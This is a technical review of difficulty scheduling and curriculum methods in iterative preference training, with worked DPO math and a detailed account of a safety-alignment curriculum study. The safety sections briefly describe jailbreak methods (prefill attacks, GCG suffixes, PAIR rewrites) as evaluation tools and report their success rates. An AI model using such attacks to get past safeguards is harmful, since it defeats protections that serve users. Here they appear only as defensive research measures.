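# Difficulty scheduling in iterative preference training and its effect on robust alignment

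## How iterative preference training works and what makes an example hard

Iterative preference training adjusts a language model's behaviour in repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to a set of prompts, a judge marks some answers as better than others, and training makes the model more likely to produce the better ones. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Developers use the method to make chat models more helpful and to suppress habits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts.

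The training data change as the model does. Early on, a model's worst answers are often plainly bad. After a few rounds they may be nearly as good as its best ones, which makes it harder for the judge to tell them apart. Trainers can also raise the difficulty on purpose, by ordering examples from easy to hard, by choosing problems that the model often gets wrong, or by searching for prompts that make it misbehave. Researchers disagree about whether rising difficulty produces good behaviour that carries over to new situations or only corrects behaviour on the cases in the training set. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because "difficulty" has at least five meanings in this literature, and data that are hard in one sense can be easy in another.

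### One round of training

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe a common version of iterative training. Before the first round, the trainers use an existing set of labelled pairs to fit a preference model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers a person would favour. In each round, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the trainers pair the two for which the preference model predicts the clearest preference, in effect the best and the worst. They update the language model on the new pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the updated model then answers a new batch of prompts.

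Most steps have variants. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sample five answers per prompt, score each with a network called a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. In self-rewarding training, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model scores its own answers. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses the model's own judgements to reduce sycophancy. In all these designs, the rejected answer is a self-generated negative, written by the model in training or an earlier version of it. The SPIN method also uses self-generated negatives but takes every chosen answer from a fixed dataset.

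DPO also needs a reference model, a frozen copy against which it measures change, and studies choose this model differently. The sycophancy study uses the initial model throughout. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) resets the reference each cycle to the model that cycle starts from. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which runs three rounds, merges the current model with its predecessors and uses the result as the reference. The choice of reference affects which pairs influence training most.

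Each round builds on the last, so the loop depends heavily on its judge. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds on a model with 2.8 billion parameters and tracked its win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that its answers won. With clean labels, the average win rate rose from 41% after the first round to 62% and then 73%, compared with 63% for plain DPO on the fixed dataset. When they flipped 45% of the labels used to fit the judge, the win rate fell from 19% to 13% and then 11%, compared with 38% for plain DPO.

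### What sets the size of an update

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a simple model of choice. Each answer has a hidden score, or reward, and the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It equals σ(difference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The usual goal of training is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best model π for a given reward then satisfies

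$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the reference model, and β a constant that sets how costly drift is. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two answers to that prompt. What remains is a reward that trainers can read off the model's own probabilities, with no separate reward model. Writing y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

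$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = s(y_w) - s(y_l), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

s(y) is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under π_θ, the model in training, and its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio gap, Δ, measures how much training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Researchers call this side effect likelihood displacement.

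For a single pair, the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the update, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

With β fixed, two factors determine how strongly a pair moves the model. One is the weight, 1 − σ(βΔ), which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong ranking. The other is the bracket, the difference between the gradients of the two answers.

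The value β = 0.1 is the usual default, according to Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. At that setting the weight behaves as follows:

| Log-ratio gap Δ | Probability given to the correct ranking | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +10 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| +40 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A gap of 10 means that the ratio of the two probabilities has changed by a factor of about 22,000, but small changes per token can produce it, because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token of a 200-token chosen answer becomes about 5% more probable and the rejected answer's probability stays the same, the gap is already close to 10. A pair at +40 has almost stopped contributing, though this depends on β. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues,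 2025) uses β = 0.01, at which a pair at +40 still has a weight of 0.40 and weights differ little from pair to pair.

The zero row shows why the choice of reference model matters. If the trainer resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, every gap starts at zero and every pair starts with a weight of 0.50, however obvious or subtle the difference between its answers. If the trainer keeps the original reference, pairs that resemble those the model has already learned start with smaller weights.

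The bracket is the direction that would make the chosen answer more probable minus the direction that would do the same for the rejected one. The two directions nearly cancel when the answers are nearly alike. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. They also found that over four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold and their internal representations grew more similar. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that each answer is a smooth function of one internal vector. In practice, two paraphrases can lie close together in that space and still share few words, but it is plausible that the bracket tends to shrink as the answers become more alike.

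Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reach a different conclusion by analysing only the weight. They argue that the pairs with the smallest gaps carry the strongest training signal, because among correctly ranked pairs the weight peaks when the gap is zero. Their expression for the gradient also contains the gradient difference, and leaving it out can reverse the answer. For example, suppose a near-duplicate pair has a weight of 0.50. A pair with a weight of 0.27 but ten times the gradient difference produces an update more than five times as large.

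Qi and colleagues usually compute the gaps with a model that has already had preference training, then use the selected pairs to train a different model. That second model starts with every pair's weight at 0.50. Pairs with small gaps may still be informative, but the weight cannot be the whole reason.

### Five meanings of difficulty

The most direct measure of a pair's difficulty is its quality margin. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the rejected answer's rating from the chosen answer's rating and calls the pair difficult when the difference is small. In two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs) and an Argilla collection (about 7,000), roughly half the pairs have a margin below 1.0 rating point. The margin is easy to compute because the ratings come with the data, but it inherits the rater's errors, and a small margin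 may reflect either a fine distinction or noise. The gap that Qi and colleagues use is similar, but it is computed from a model's log-probabilities instead of ratings.

Other researchers measure the difficulty of the prompt rather than of the response pair. Xiao and colleagues sample ten answers to a prompt, which they found was enough for a stable ranking, and average their rewards. The lower the average, the harder the prompt. The rankings for two different models had a correlation of about 0.68, so difficulty depends partly on the prompt and partly on the model. It also depends on the reward model. One that gives short answers low scores would make a prompt look hard even if the language model always answered it correctly and briefly.

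Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by validation loss. They split the data in half, train on one half, and compute the DPO loss on the pairs in the other. A high loss means a model trained on similar pairs still ranks the two answers wrongly or with little confidence. They use validation loss as a substitute for the "learned step", which takes more compute to measure. The learned step is the point in training after which the model consistently gives the correct ranking a probability above about 60%. The two measures had a correlation above 0.92 for each of the four models they tested.

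When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, researchers usually measure difficulty by the success rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, define difficulty as one minus this share and estimate it from 32 samples. They recompute it during training because a problem that is hard for one checkpoint may be easy for the next, and some problems move back and forth. A quality margin, by contrast, does not change after the rater sets it. In the extreme case, every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, single out such problems because training on them can do harm. A more basic obstacle in a preference loop is that these problems provide no correct sample to use as the chosen answer.

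Finally, a prompt can be hard because someone designed it to make the model fail. A misleading hint, a disguise or pressure on the model can make even a trivial question hard. The natural measure of this difficulty is the attack success rate, the share of such attempts that work. In adversarial self-play, a second model writes these prompts.

Besides these five measures, the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists others based on a text's length and its perplexity, meaning how improbable the text is under a model.

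An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a trainer has three preference pairs, with ratings and rewards on the same ten-point scale and β = 0.1. Pair A comes from a simple sum that the model always gets right, and the chosen answer is only a little clearer than the rejected one. Pair B comes from a competition problem that the model solves one time in ten, and the chosen answer is right while the rejected one is wrong. Pair C comes from an ordinary factual question where the user confidently suggests a false answer, and the model agrees with it four times out of ten.

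| Pair | Quality margin | Average reward | Success rate | Validation loss | Built to make the model fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: simple sum | 0.5 | 8.8 | 100% | 0.69 | No |
| B: competition problem | 6.0 | 2.6 | 10% | 0.31 | No |
| C: misleading suggestion | 3.0 | 5.8 | 60% | 1.31 | Yes |

A is the hardest pair by quality margin, B by average reward or success rate, and C by validation loss. C is also the only adversarial prompt. A curriculum is the rule for when the model trains on examples of each difficulty. An easy-to-hard curriculum would run B, C, A if sorted by margin and A, C, B, the exact reverse, if sorted by average reward. Two studies can therefore both report that "hard examples hurt" even though they removed opposite ends of the same dataset.

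### Durable generalisation and brittle fixes

A fix is brittle if it improves behaviour only on the training cases. To generalise durably, the good behaviour must also appear on new kinds of prompt, hold up under deliberate attack, and survive further training. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Checking how a model handles new kinds of prompt requires an out-of-distribution test, and even a small change to the prompts can expose a problem. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models to resist unsupported hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. They used consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the hint, but the test would also suit preference training. All the training hints came before the question. When test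 hints of the trained type also came before the question, each of the four methods removed at least 80% of the cases in which a wrong hint overturned a right answer. When the hints came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28% of such cases.

Gupta and colleagues also tested correct hints, which lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. The models had learned to discount hints without judging whether they were correct. A good test therefore needs some cases where the trained habit is the wrong response.

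An attack is a harsher test than a new set of prompts because the attacker keeps searching until something works, and can find a weakness that a thousand new questions might miss. For the same reason, a low attack success rate means more when the attacks differ from those in training.

For survival under later training, Plaut offers a direct measure. He first trained models to act safely on simulated tasks with software tools, then trained them again for helpfulness alone, and compared the result with models that had only the helpfulness training:

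$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

A value of 1 means that the second stage preserved the whole gain, and 0 means that it erased it. Plaut found 84% persistence on tasks held out from training. Results measured right after training cannot replace this check. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reviews evidence that how a model acquires a skill affects how long the skill lasts, even though the difference isn't visible at the time. A skill can also appear lost when it isn't. In some of that study's models, mathematical ability that seemed to have vanished came back after training on answer format alone.

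### Win rates and answer length

Many studies of difficulty report none of these tests and instead give a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions representing ordinary requests to a chat model. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge model estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. A high win rate is evidence of everyday helpfulness, but it is little evidence that the model will withstand attacks or later training.

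The raw figure also favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model itself to be concise or detailed, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts each verdict from which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on the public site Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

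Controlling for answer length can change the size of the measured effect of difficulty. Xiao and colleagues trained one model on the hardest quarter of their prompts and compared it with versions trained on equal numbers of easier prompts. The versions trained on easier prompts led by 13 points on raw win rate, but their answers were about 40% longer. With length controlled, the lead was 5 points.

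## The case for moving from easy pairs to hard ones

The most common proposal is to start with easy preference pairs and move towards hard ones. Its supporters argue that easy pairs teach a general distinction, which hard pairs then refine. For example, a refusal paired with step-by-step instructions for fraud shows the model what kind of answer the trainers want, and a later pair of cautious answers that differ only in how much they reveal shows it how much is acceptable. If the subtle pair came first, the model might miss the relevant difference, and training could reinforce something incidental, such as length or wording. On this view, increasing difficulty gradually helps good behaviour carry over to new situations, because each hard pair adjusts a rule the model has already learned instead of adding a separate exception.

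Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curriculum-RLAIF* that easy pairs have few wrong labels and are quick to learn, but that a model trained only on them copes badly with subtler cases. Hard pairs add variety but also bring more wrong labels. To check the link between difficulty and label errors, the researchers used a summarisation dataset whose annotators had rated their confidence in each comparison from 1 to 9. A 70-billion-parameter judge model labelled pairs less accurately as the annotators' confidence fell.

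Some evidence also suggests that DPO learns clear and subtle distinctions differently. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) used DPO to teach Llama 2 7B to agree with some statements and reject others. Across five behaviours, how the training loss changed over time depended strongly on how far apart the two groups of statements were. However, the experiment trained only the model's final layer, so the result may not hold for a full preference training run.

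### From simple shapes to a growing pool

The idea of starting small goes back at least to 1993, when Jeffrey Elman trained a network on a simple grammar, with results that later researchers disputed. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea its usual name and a formal definition. Let P(z) be the full distribution of training examples, and let λ run from 0 at the start of the curriculum to 1 at the end. At each point the model trains on a reweighted distribution

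$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z), \qquad 0 \le W_\lambda(z) \le 1, \qquad W_1(z) = 1$$

where W is the weight on example z. The definition requires the examples to become more varied over time (formally, the entropy of Q must rise) and forbids any example's weight from falling. Hard examples therefore join the easy ones and never replace them.

Bengio and colleagues explained why starting with easy examples might help by analogy with continuation methods in optimisation. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and training can settle in a poor one. A continuation method first minimises a smoothed version of the loss, then gradually removes the smoothing, in the hope that the early solution lies near a good final one. Training on easy examples might serve the same purpose as minimising the smoothed loss.

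The main image experiment trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The easy training set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Across 20 random seeds, the network made the fewest errors on the full range of shapes when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 passes on the easy set. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone did not explain the gain.

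Another of their experiments supports a different explanation, that easy examples can help simply because they are cleaner. A linear classifier trained only on examples that fell on the correct side of the ideal boundary had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.1% for one trained on examples of all kinds. That test involved no ordering. A study that puts clean pairs first therefore needs some way to separate the effect of ordering from the effect of cleaner data.

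Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) showed in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* that an ideal curriculum changes the shape of the optimisation problem but, under mild conditions, does not change its best solution. The order of examples can still affect how fast training proceeds and which solution it reaches.

The schedule that safety researchers later borrowed comes from machine translation. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ranked sentences by length or by the rarity of their words. At step t, the model could train only on the easiest share c(t) of the data, which they called its competence. They wanted new examples to arrive more slowly as the pool grew, because the model draws any one example from a large pool less often. Setting the growth rate inversely proportional to the pool's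 size, dc/dt = P/c for a constant P, and requiring the pool to grow from c₀ to 1 over T steps, gives

$$c(t) = \sqrt{c_0^2 + (1 - c_0^2)\,t/T} \qquad \text{for } t \le T$$

Training began with the easiest 1% of sentences (c₀ = 0.01), and the model could use the whole dataset from step T onwards. The pool reaches half the data after a quarter of the schedule, whereas a linear schedule needs about half of the schedule to get there.

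On 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, the square-root schedule with the word-rarity ranking raised a transformer's score from 27.95 to 30.16 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It also matched the final score of the transformer trained without the schedule in 55% of the steps. An older type of network, which is easier to train, gained only 0.09 points. If curricula mainly help when optimisation is unstable, the translation results are weak evidence for preference training, which starts from a model that has already learned a lot.

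The growing pool also changes how often the model sees each example. Suppose c₀ is close to zero and an example is harder than a fraction d of the data. It enters the pool at time d²T, and by time T the model has drawn it

$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 2(1-d)$$

times as often as the average example. The model sees the easiest examples about twice as often as average and the hardest tenth only a tenth as often. Training beyond T narrows the ratio, but until then the schedule partly works by giving hard examples less influence. An experiment that compares it with random order therefore tests two changes at once.

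Despite its name, this "competence" depends on training time, not on how well the model is doing. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) raises this objection for tasks with little data, where a model improves slowly at first. Its method sets the pace by the model's performance on a development set.

### Curri-DPO and shrinking quality gaps

Pattnaik and colleagues brought the approach to language-model preference training in 2024 with Curri-DPO. It forms three pairs from the ranked answers to each prompt and trains on them in order, from the widest quality gap to the narrowest. Between stages it replaces the reference model with the current model. This is not strictly a curriculum by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because training stops using the wide-gap pairs when their stage ends.

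*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies a similar method to image generators. A reward model ranks several images made from the same text. Training begins with pairs that are far apart in the ranking and moves to close neighbours, where the better image is less obvious. Both methods define difficulty only by the gap in quality within each pair.

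### Staged-Competence

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) is the most direct test of whether easy-to-hard training makes good behaviour more robust. Its method, Staged-Competence, combines Curri-DPO's stages and reference updates with the growing training pool used by Platanios and colleagues.

Difficulty is scored once, before training. The starting model answers each prompt, and a small sentence encoder converts this answer and the two answers in the pair into vectors. The score compares how close the model's answer is to the chosen answer and to the rejected one. A pair is easy if the model's answer resembles the chosen answer and hard if it resembles the rejected one. The scores therefore depend on the model being trained, but they are not updated as it improves.

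Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the pairs by difficulty and divide them into three buckets, one for each stage.
2. Within a stage, start with the easiest pairs and widen the pool on the competence schedule, beginning at 1%.
3. At the end of the stage, make the current model the new reference and move to the next bucket.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals. They drew their pairs from two public safety datasets and used a judge model to discard every pair whose chosen answer was unsafe or whose rejected answer was safe. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, and they trained each model on about 7,400 of these. They ran each method with three training seeds.

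The out-of-distribution tests used harmful requests from AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI. Models trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers to 23.5% of these requests on average, compared with 9.9% for models trained with Staged-Competence. Across five kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Three of the attacks searched afresh for weaknesses in each trained model, which makes the result stronger than a test on a fixed list of attack prompts. The gain was smallest for Llama under PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, and was within the variation between seeds.

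The judge that scored these answers agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200. Thirteen of its 14 errors were harmful answers it had marked safe, so the true rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat higher for every method.

The curriculum also reduced harmful answers in categories that the training data rarely covered. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. Harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in these rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in percentage points was nearly twice as large for the rare categories, but the proportional reductions were almost equal, at 75% for the rare categories and 73% for the common ones.

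Earlier researchers had found that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer, so a model forced past its opening refusal continues with the harmful answer. To examine later tokens, Kumar and colleagues measured how much less probable training had made each token in 200 rejected answers from held-out data. Between positions 20 and 100, the average log-probability fell by 3.3 with standard DPO and by 9.0 with Staged-Competence. This means a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less probable with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less probable with Staged-Competence.

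This fits the results on prefill attacks, which supply the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The attacks' success rate on Qwen fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. The reduction at these later positions grew 2.7-fold, while the total reduction over the whole answer grew about threefold. That looks like stronger suppression throughout the answer, without a particular shift towards later tokens, although Kumar and colleagues describe the alignment as deeper.

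In a smaller experiment on the Qwen3 family, the advantage grew with model size. Compared with standard DPO, Staged-Competence lowered the rate of harmful answers by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. Each figure comes from a single seed, so it may be misleading. The 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to about 4% of requests in this experiment but 13% on average in the three-seed experiment, which also used a slightly smaller share of the data for training. In the single-seed setting, the rate for Staged-Competence rose to 16% with three quarters of the training data and 46% with half, worse than the 33% for standard DPO on the full set. On Llama, half the data was enough to beat standard DPO.

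### Order or stronger training?

Five training arms help show which parts of the method matter. The figures below are averages over the three models, and the harmful-answer rates are also averaged over the three test collections. The suffix attack, GCG, appends a string of tokens to a request to make the model comply.

| Arm | Order of pairs | Reference reset | Harmful answers | Prefill attack success | Suffix attack success |
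|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | No | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, random within each | Yes | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, growing pool in each | Yes | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

The sequential arm gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of order, because it keeps the original reference and doesn't sample easy pairs more often than hard ones. It cut harmful answers by about 4 percentage points, less than a third of the full gain. The growing pool reduced them much further without any resets, but it shows the model easy pairs more often.

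Most of the growing pool's lead came from Qwen, where it cut harmful answers by 19 points, compared with 4 each for the sequential and Curri-DPO arms. On Llama and Yi, all three partial methods cut harmful answers by 4 to 5 points on average, and the full method cut them by 8. Qwen's results were also the least stable, with a standard deviation of about 10 points between seeds for standard DPO on AdvBench. The growing pool may be especially useful for models that standard DPO trains poorly, but one such model is not enough to establish that.

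Resetting the reference raises a separate problem, because it changes the objective as well as the schedule. Suppose the first two stages have taught a model to refuse so well that a typical hard pair already has a log-ratio gap of +20 against the original reference. At β = 0.1, that pair would enter the third stage with a weight of 0.12. A reset restores the weight to 0.50, about four times as large.

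The effect accumulates. Rafailov and colleagues' formula implies that the best model for a reward r is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If each of K stages reaches its optimum and the next stage takes the result as its reference, the final model satisfies

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y)\right)$$

where π₀ is the starting model and r_k the reward learned in stage k. If all stages teach roughly the same reward, this is the model that a single stage would produce with β divided by K. Three stages at β = 0.1 would then allow as much total movement as one stage at about 0.033. Real training stops short of these optima, so the equivalence is only a guide, but the direction is clear. Resets loosen the tie to the starting model, whatever order the pairs come in.

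Several measurements suggest that this happened. The unsafe answers lost about three times as much log-probability under Staged-Competence as under standard DPO, and the reward margin between safe and unsafe answers grew to about 2.5 times the baseline's. On all three models, the two arms with resets also ranked held-out pairs from the training distribution most accurately. The arms that changed only the sampling ranked them about as accurately as standard DPO.

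The comparison between arms does not show how much the resets contributed to safety. Curri-DPO had almost the same rate of harmful answers as the sequential arm, which does not reset the reference model, and this suggests that resets alone add little. But adding both stages and resets to the growing pool cut harmful answers from 13.9% to 9.9% and the success rate of prefill attacks from 33.2% to 22.6%.

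The deciding experiment would keep the three stages and the reference resets but assign pairs to the buckets at random. None of the five arms does this, and none trains from hard to easy or runs standard DPO with a smaller β to match the extra movement that resets allow. Kumar and colleagues held β, the learning rate and the other settings fixed across methods to keep the comparison fair, but the same settings let the model move further when the reference resets.

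Stronger training would still be useful if it made models safer without side effects, and the side effects here were modest. The models almost never refused the harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark, so they had not learned to refuse everything. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points compared with standard DPO. It remains uncertain whether trainers need the curriculum to get this result or could get it by strengthening ordinary DPO training.

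The experiment also differs from iterative preference training in ways that limit what it shows about rising difficulty. All the rejected answers came from fixed datasets, so the model never trained on its own latest mistakes. The training adjusted only small adapters attached to parts of the network, and Kumar and colleagues note that the advantage might not hold under full fine-tuning. Because of the filtering, even the hardest pairs contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. In most preference data, the hardest pairs include many doubtful labels, which is one reason Gao and colleagues leave those pairs out and Pang and colleagues train the model only to imitate the chosen answers in those pairs.

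Kumar and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a noisier set of about 45,000 pairs, with one run per model. Harmful answers fell from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. The benefit persisted despite the noise, but Llama still gave harmful answers to most harmful requests.

### Order in reward-model training

Lin and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem of resets, because they apply the curriculum to a separate reward model, which has no reference to replace. The language model then learns from that reward model through reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues control difficulty by how they generate the answers, in three kinds of pair:

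- In a contrastive pair, one prompt asks the model for a good answer and another asks for a bad one, so the difference is usually obvious.
- A bridging pair sets one of these guided answers against an ordinary answer.
- A random pair consists of two ordinary answers, which a judge model has to compare.

The reward model trains on contrastive pairs, then on two sets of bridging pairs, and finally on random pairs, using a quarter of the prompts at each stage. Lin and colleagues tested the method on three base models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's. For Llama 3 8B, training on random pairs alone gave win rates of 88% on harmlessness, 90% on helpfulness and 85% on summarisation. The curriculum raised these to 93%, 95% and 92%.

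They also changed the order of the stages but kept the same types of data. Shuffling the stages lowered Llama's three win rates to 86%, 87% and 85%, and reversing them lowered the rates to 80%, 82% and 81%. The reversed curriculum did worse than random pairs alone, even though it contained a wider range of difficulty. This is the strongest evidence here that order itself can matter.

The results could reflect the data used in the final stage of training more than the gradual rise in difficulty, because the last material a network trains on often has the most influence. An easy-to-hard curriculum ends on random pairs of ordinary answers, the kind the reward model has to score during reinforcement learning, while the reversed curriculum ends on artificial contrasts.

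A simpler comparison by Lin and colleagues supports this caution. They sorted only random pairs from easy to hard, so all stages contained the same type of data. When a large outside reward model measured difficulty by score gap, sorting improved all three win rates on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On Llama, the benefit depended on which model measured the gaps. With the outside model's gaps, sorting raised summarisation from 85% to 89% but lowered harmlessness from 88% to 85% and helpfulness from 90% to 87%. When the reward model in training measured the gaps, Llama improved on all three tasks, though by only one point on harmlessness and helpfulness.

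### Separate schedules for prompts and answers

A single ranking also treats a hard prompt and a close comparison as the same kind of difficulty. The 2D-Curri-DPO method instead grades each pair on both the complexity of its prompt and how easily its answers can be told apart. Its developers report better results than standard DPO and earlier curricula on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench, Vicuna Bench and WizardLM.

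Li, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *What Do LLMs Learn First?*, found that models learned to handle complex prompts quickly in early training but learned to separate close answers more gradually. Their method, DECOPO, therefore keeps a separate schedule for each and adjusts both during training. A model trained with it on UltraFeedback reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.3% on AlpacaEval 2, about 2 percentage points above other curricula. DECOPO also matched a baseline trained on all the data while using 75% of it.

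These are modest gains in everyday helpfulness, and they are only indirect evidence about resistance to attacks. The difference in learning speed matters more for the easy-to-hard view. If that difference holds more widely, a fixed ranking will introduce complex prompts too late, close comparisons too early, or both.

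## The case for matching difficulty to the model's ability

An easy-to-hard schedule usually fixes the order of examples before training starts, so the examples can become too hard or too easy for the model. The alternative is to keep measuring the model's ability and choose examples to match, so that difficulty rises only as fast as the model improves. On this view, preference pairs that the model already ranks correctly waste training, and pairs that are much too hard may teach it the wrong lesson. Reinforcement learning researchers apply a similar idea when they filter problems by the model's success rate.

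Matching difficulty to ability has a mathematical basis in adaptive testing, which examiners developed to measure people accurately with few questions. The theory gives an exact rule for choosing the next question. It is less clear that this rule suits training, which is meant to change an ability rather than measure it.

### Ability, difficulty and information

Adaptive testing rests on item response theory, which predicts whether a test-taker will answer a question (an "item") correctly. Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces its main models to Frederic Lord in 1952, Georg Rasch in 1960 and Allan Birnbaum in 1968. The simplest is the one-parameter logistic model, which is equivalent to Rasch's:

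$$p = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and σ is the function that appears in the DPO loss. When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has an even chance. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(a(\theta - b)\bigr)$$

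Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, argued that real test items differ in discrimination. In data from five tests and 3,805 examinees, discrimination varied across items at least five times as much as sampling error could explain.

Birnbaum also defined how much information a score carries about ability. He took the slope of the average score as ability changes, squared it, and divided by the score's variance. For one item marked 0 or 1, the average score is p and the variance is p(1 − p). Differentiating the two-parameter model gives a slope of a·p(1 − p), so

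$$I(\theta) = \frac{\bigl[a\,p(1-p)\bigr]^2}{p(1-p)} = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

An item's Fisher information is a²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer and a is the item's discrimination. It reaches its maximum of a²/4 when p is one half, which happens when ability θ equals the item's difficulty b. If the answers are independent given ability, the information from separate items adds up. In a long test, the variance of the ability estimate is close to one divided by the total information.

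The table gives the values for a = 1. The last column shows how many such items a test would need for a standard error of 0.5, which requires a total information of 4.

| Gap between ability and difficulty | Chance of success if the item is too easy | Information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 21 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 39 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 89 |

An item gives the same information whether it is too easy or too hard by a given amount, because its answer is equally predictable either way. A small mismatch loses little information, but a test made of items three units from the model's ability needs more than five times as many items as a well-matched test to give the same information.

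Higher discrimination (a) makes the peak in information taller but narrower. An item with a = 2 carries four times as much information as one with a = 1 when difficulty equals ability, but less when difficulty and ability differ by 2.

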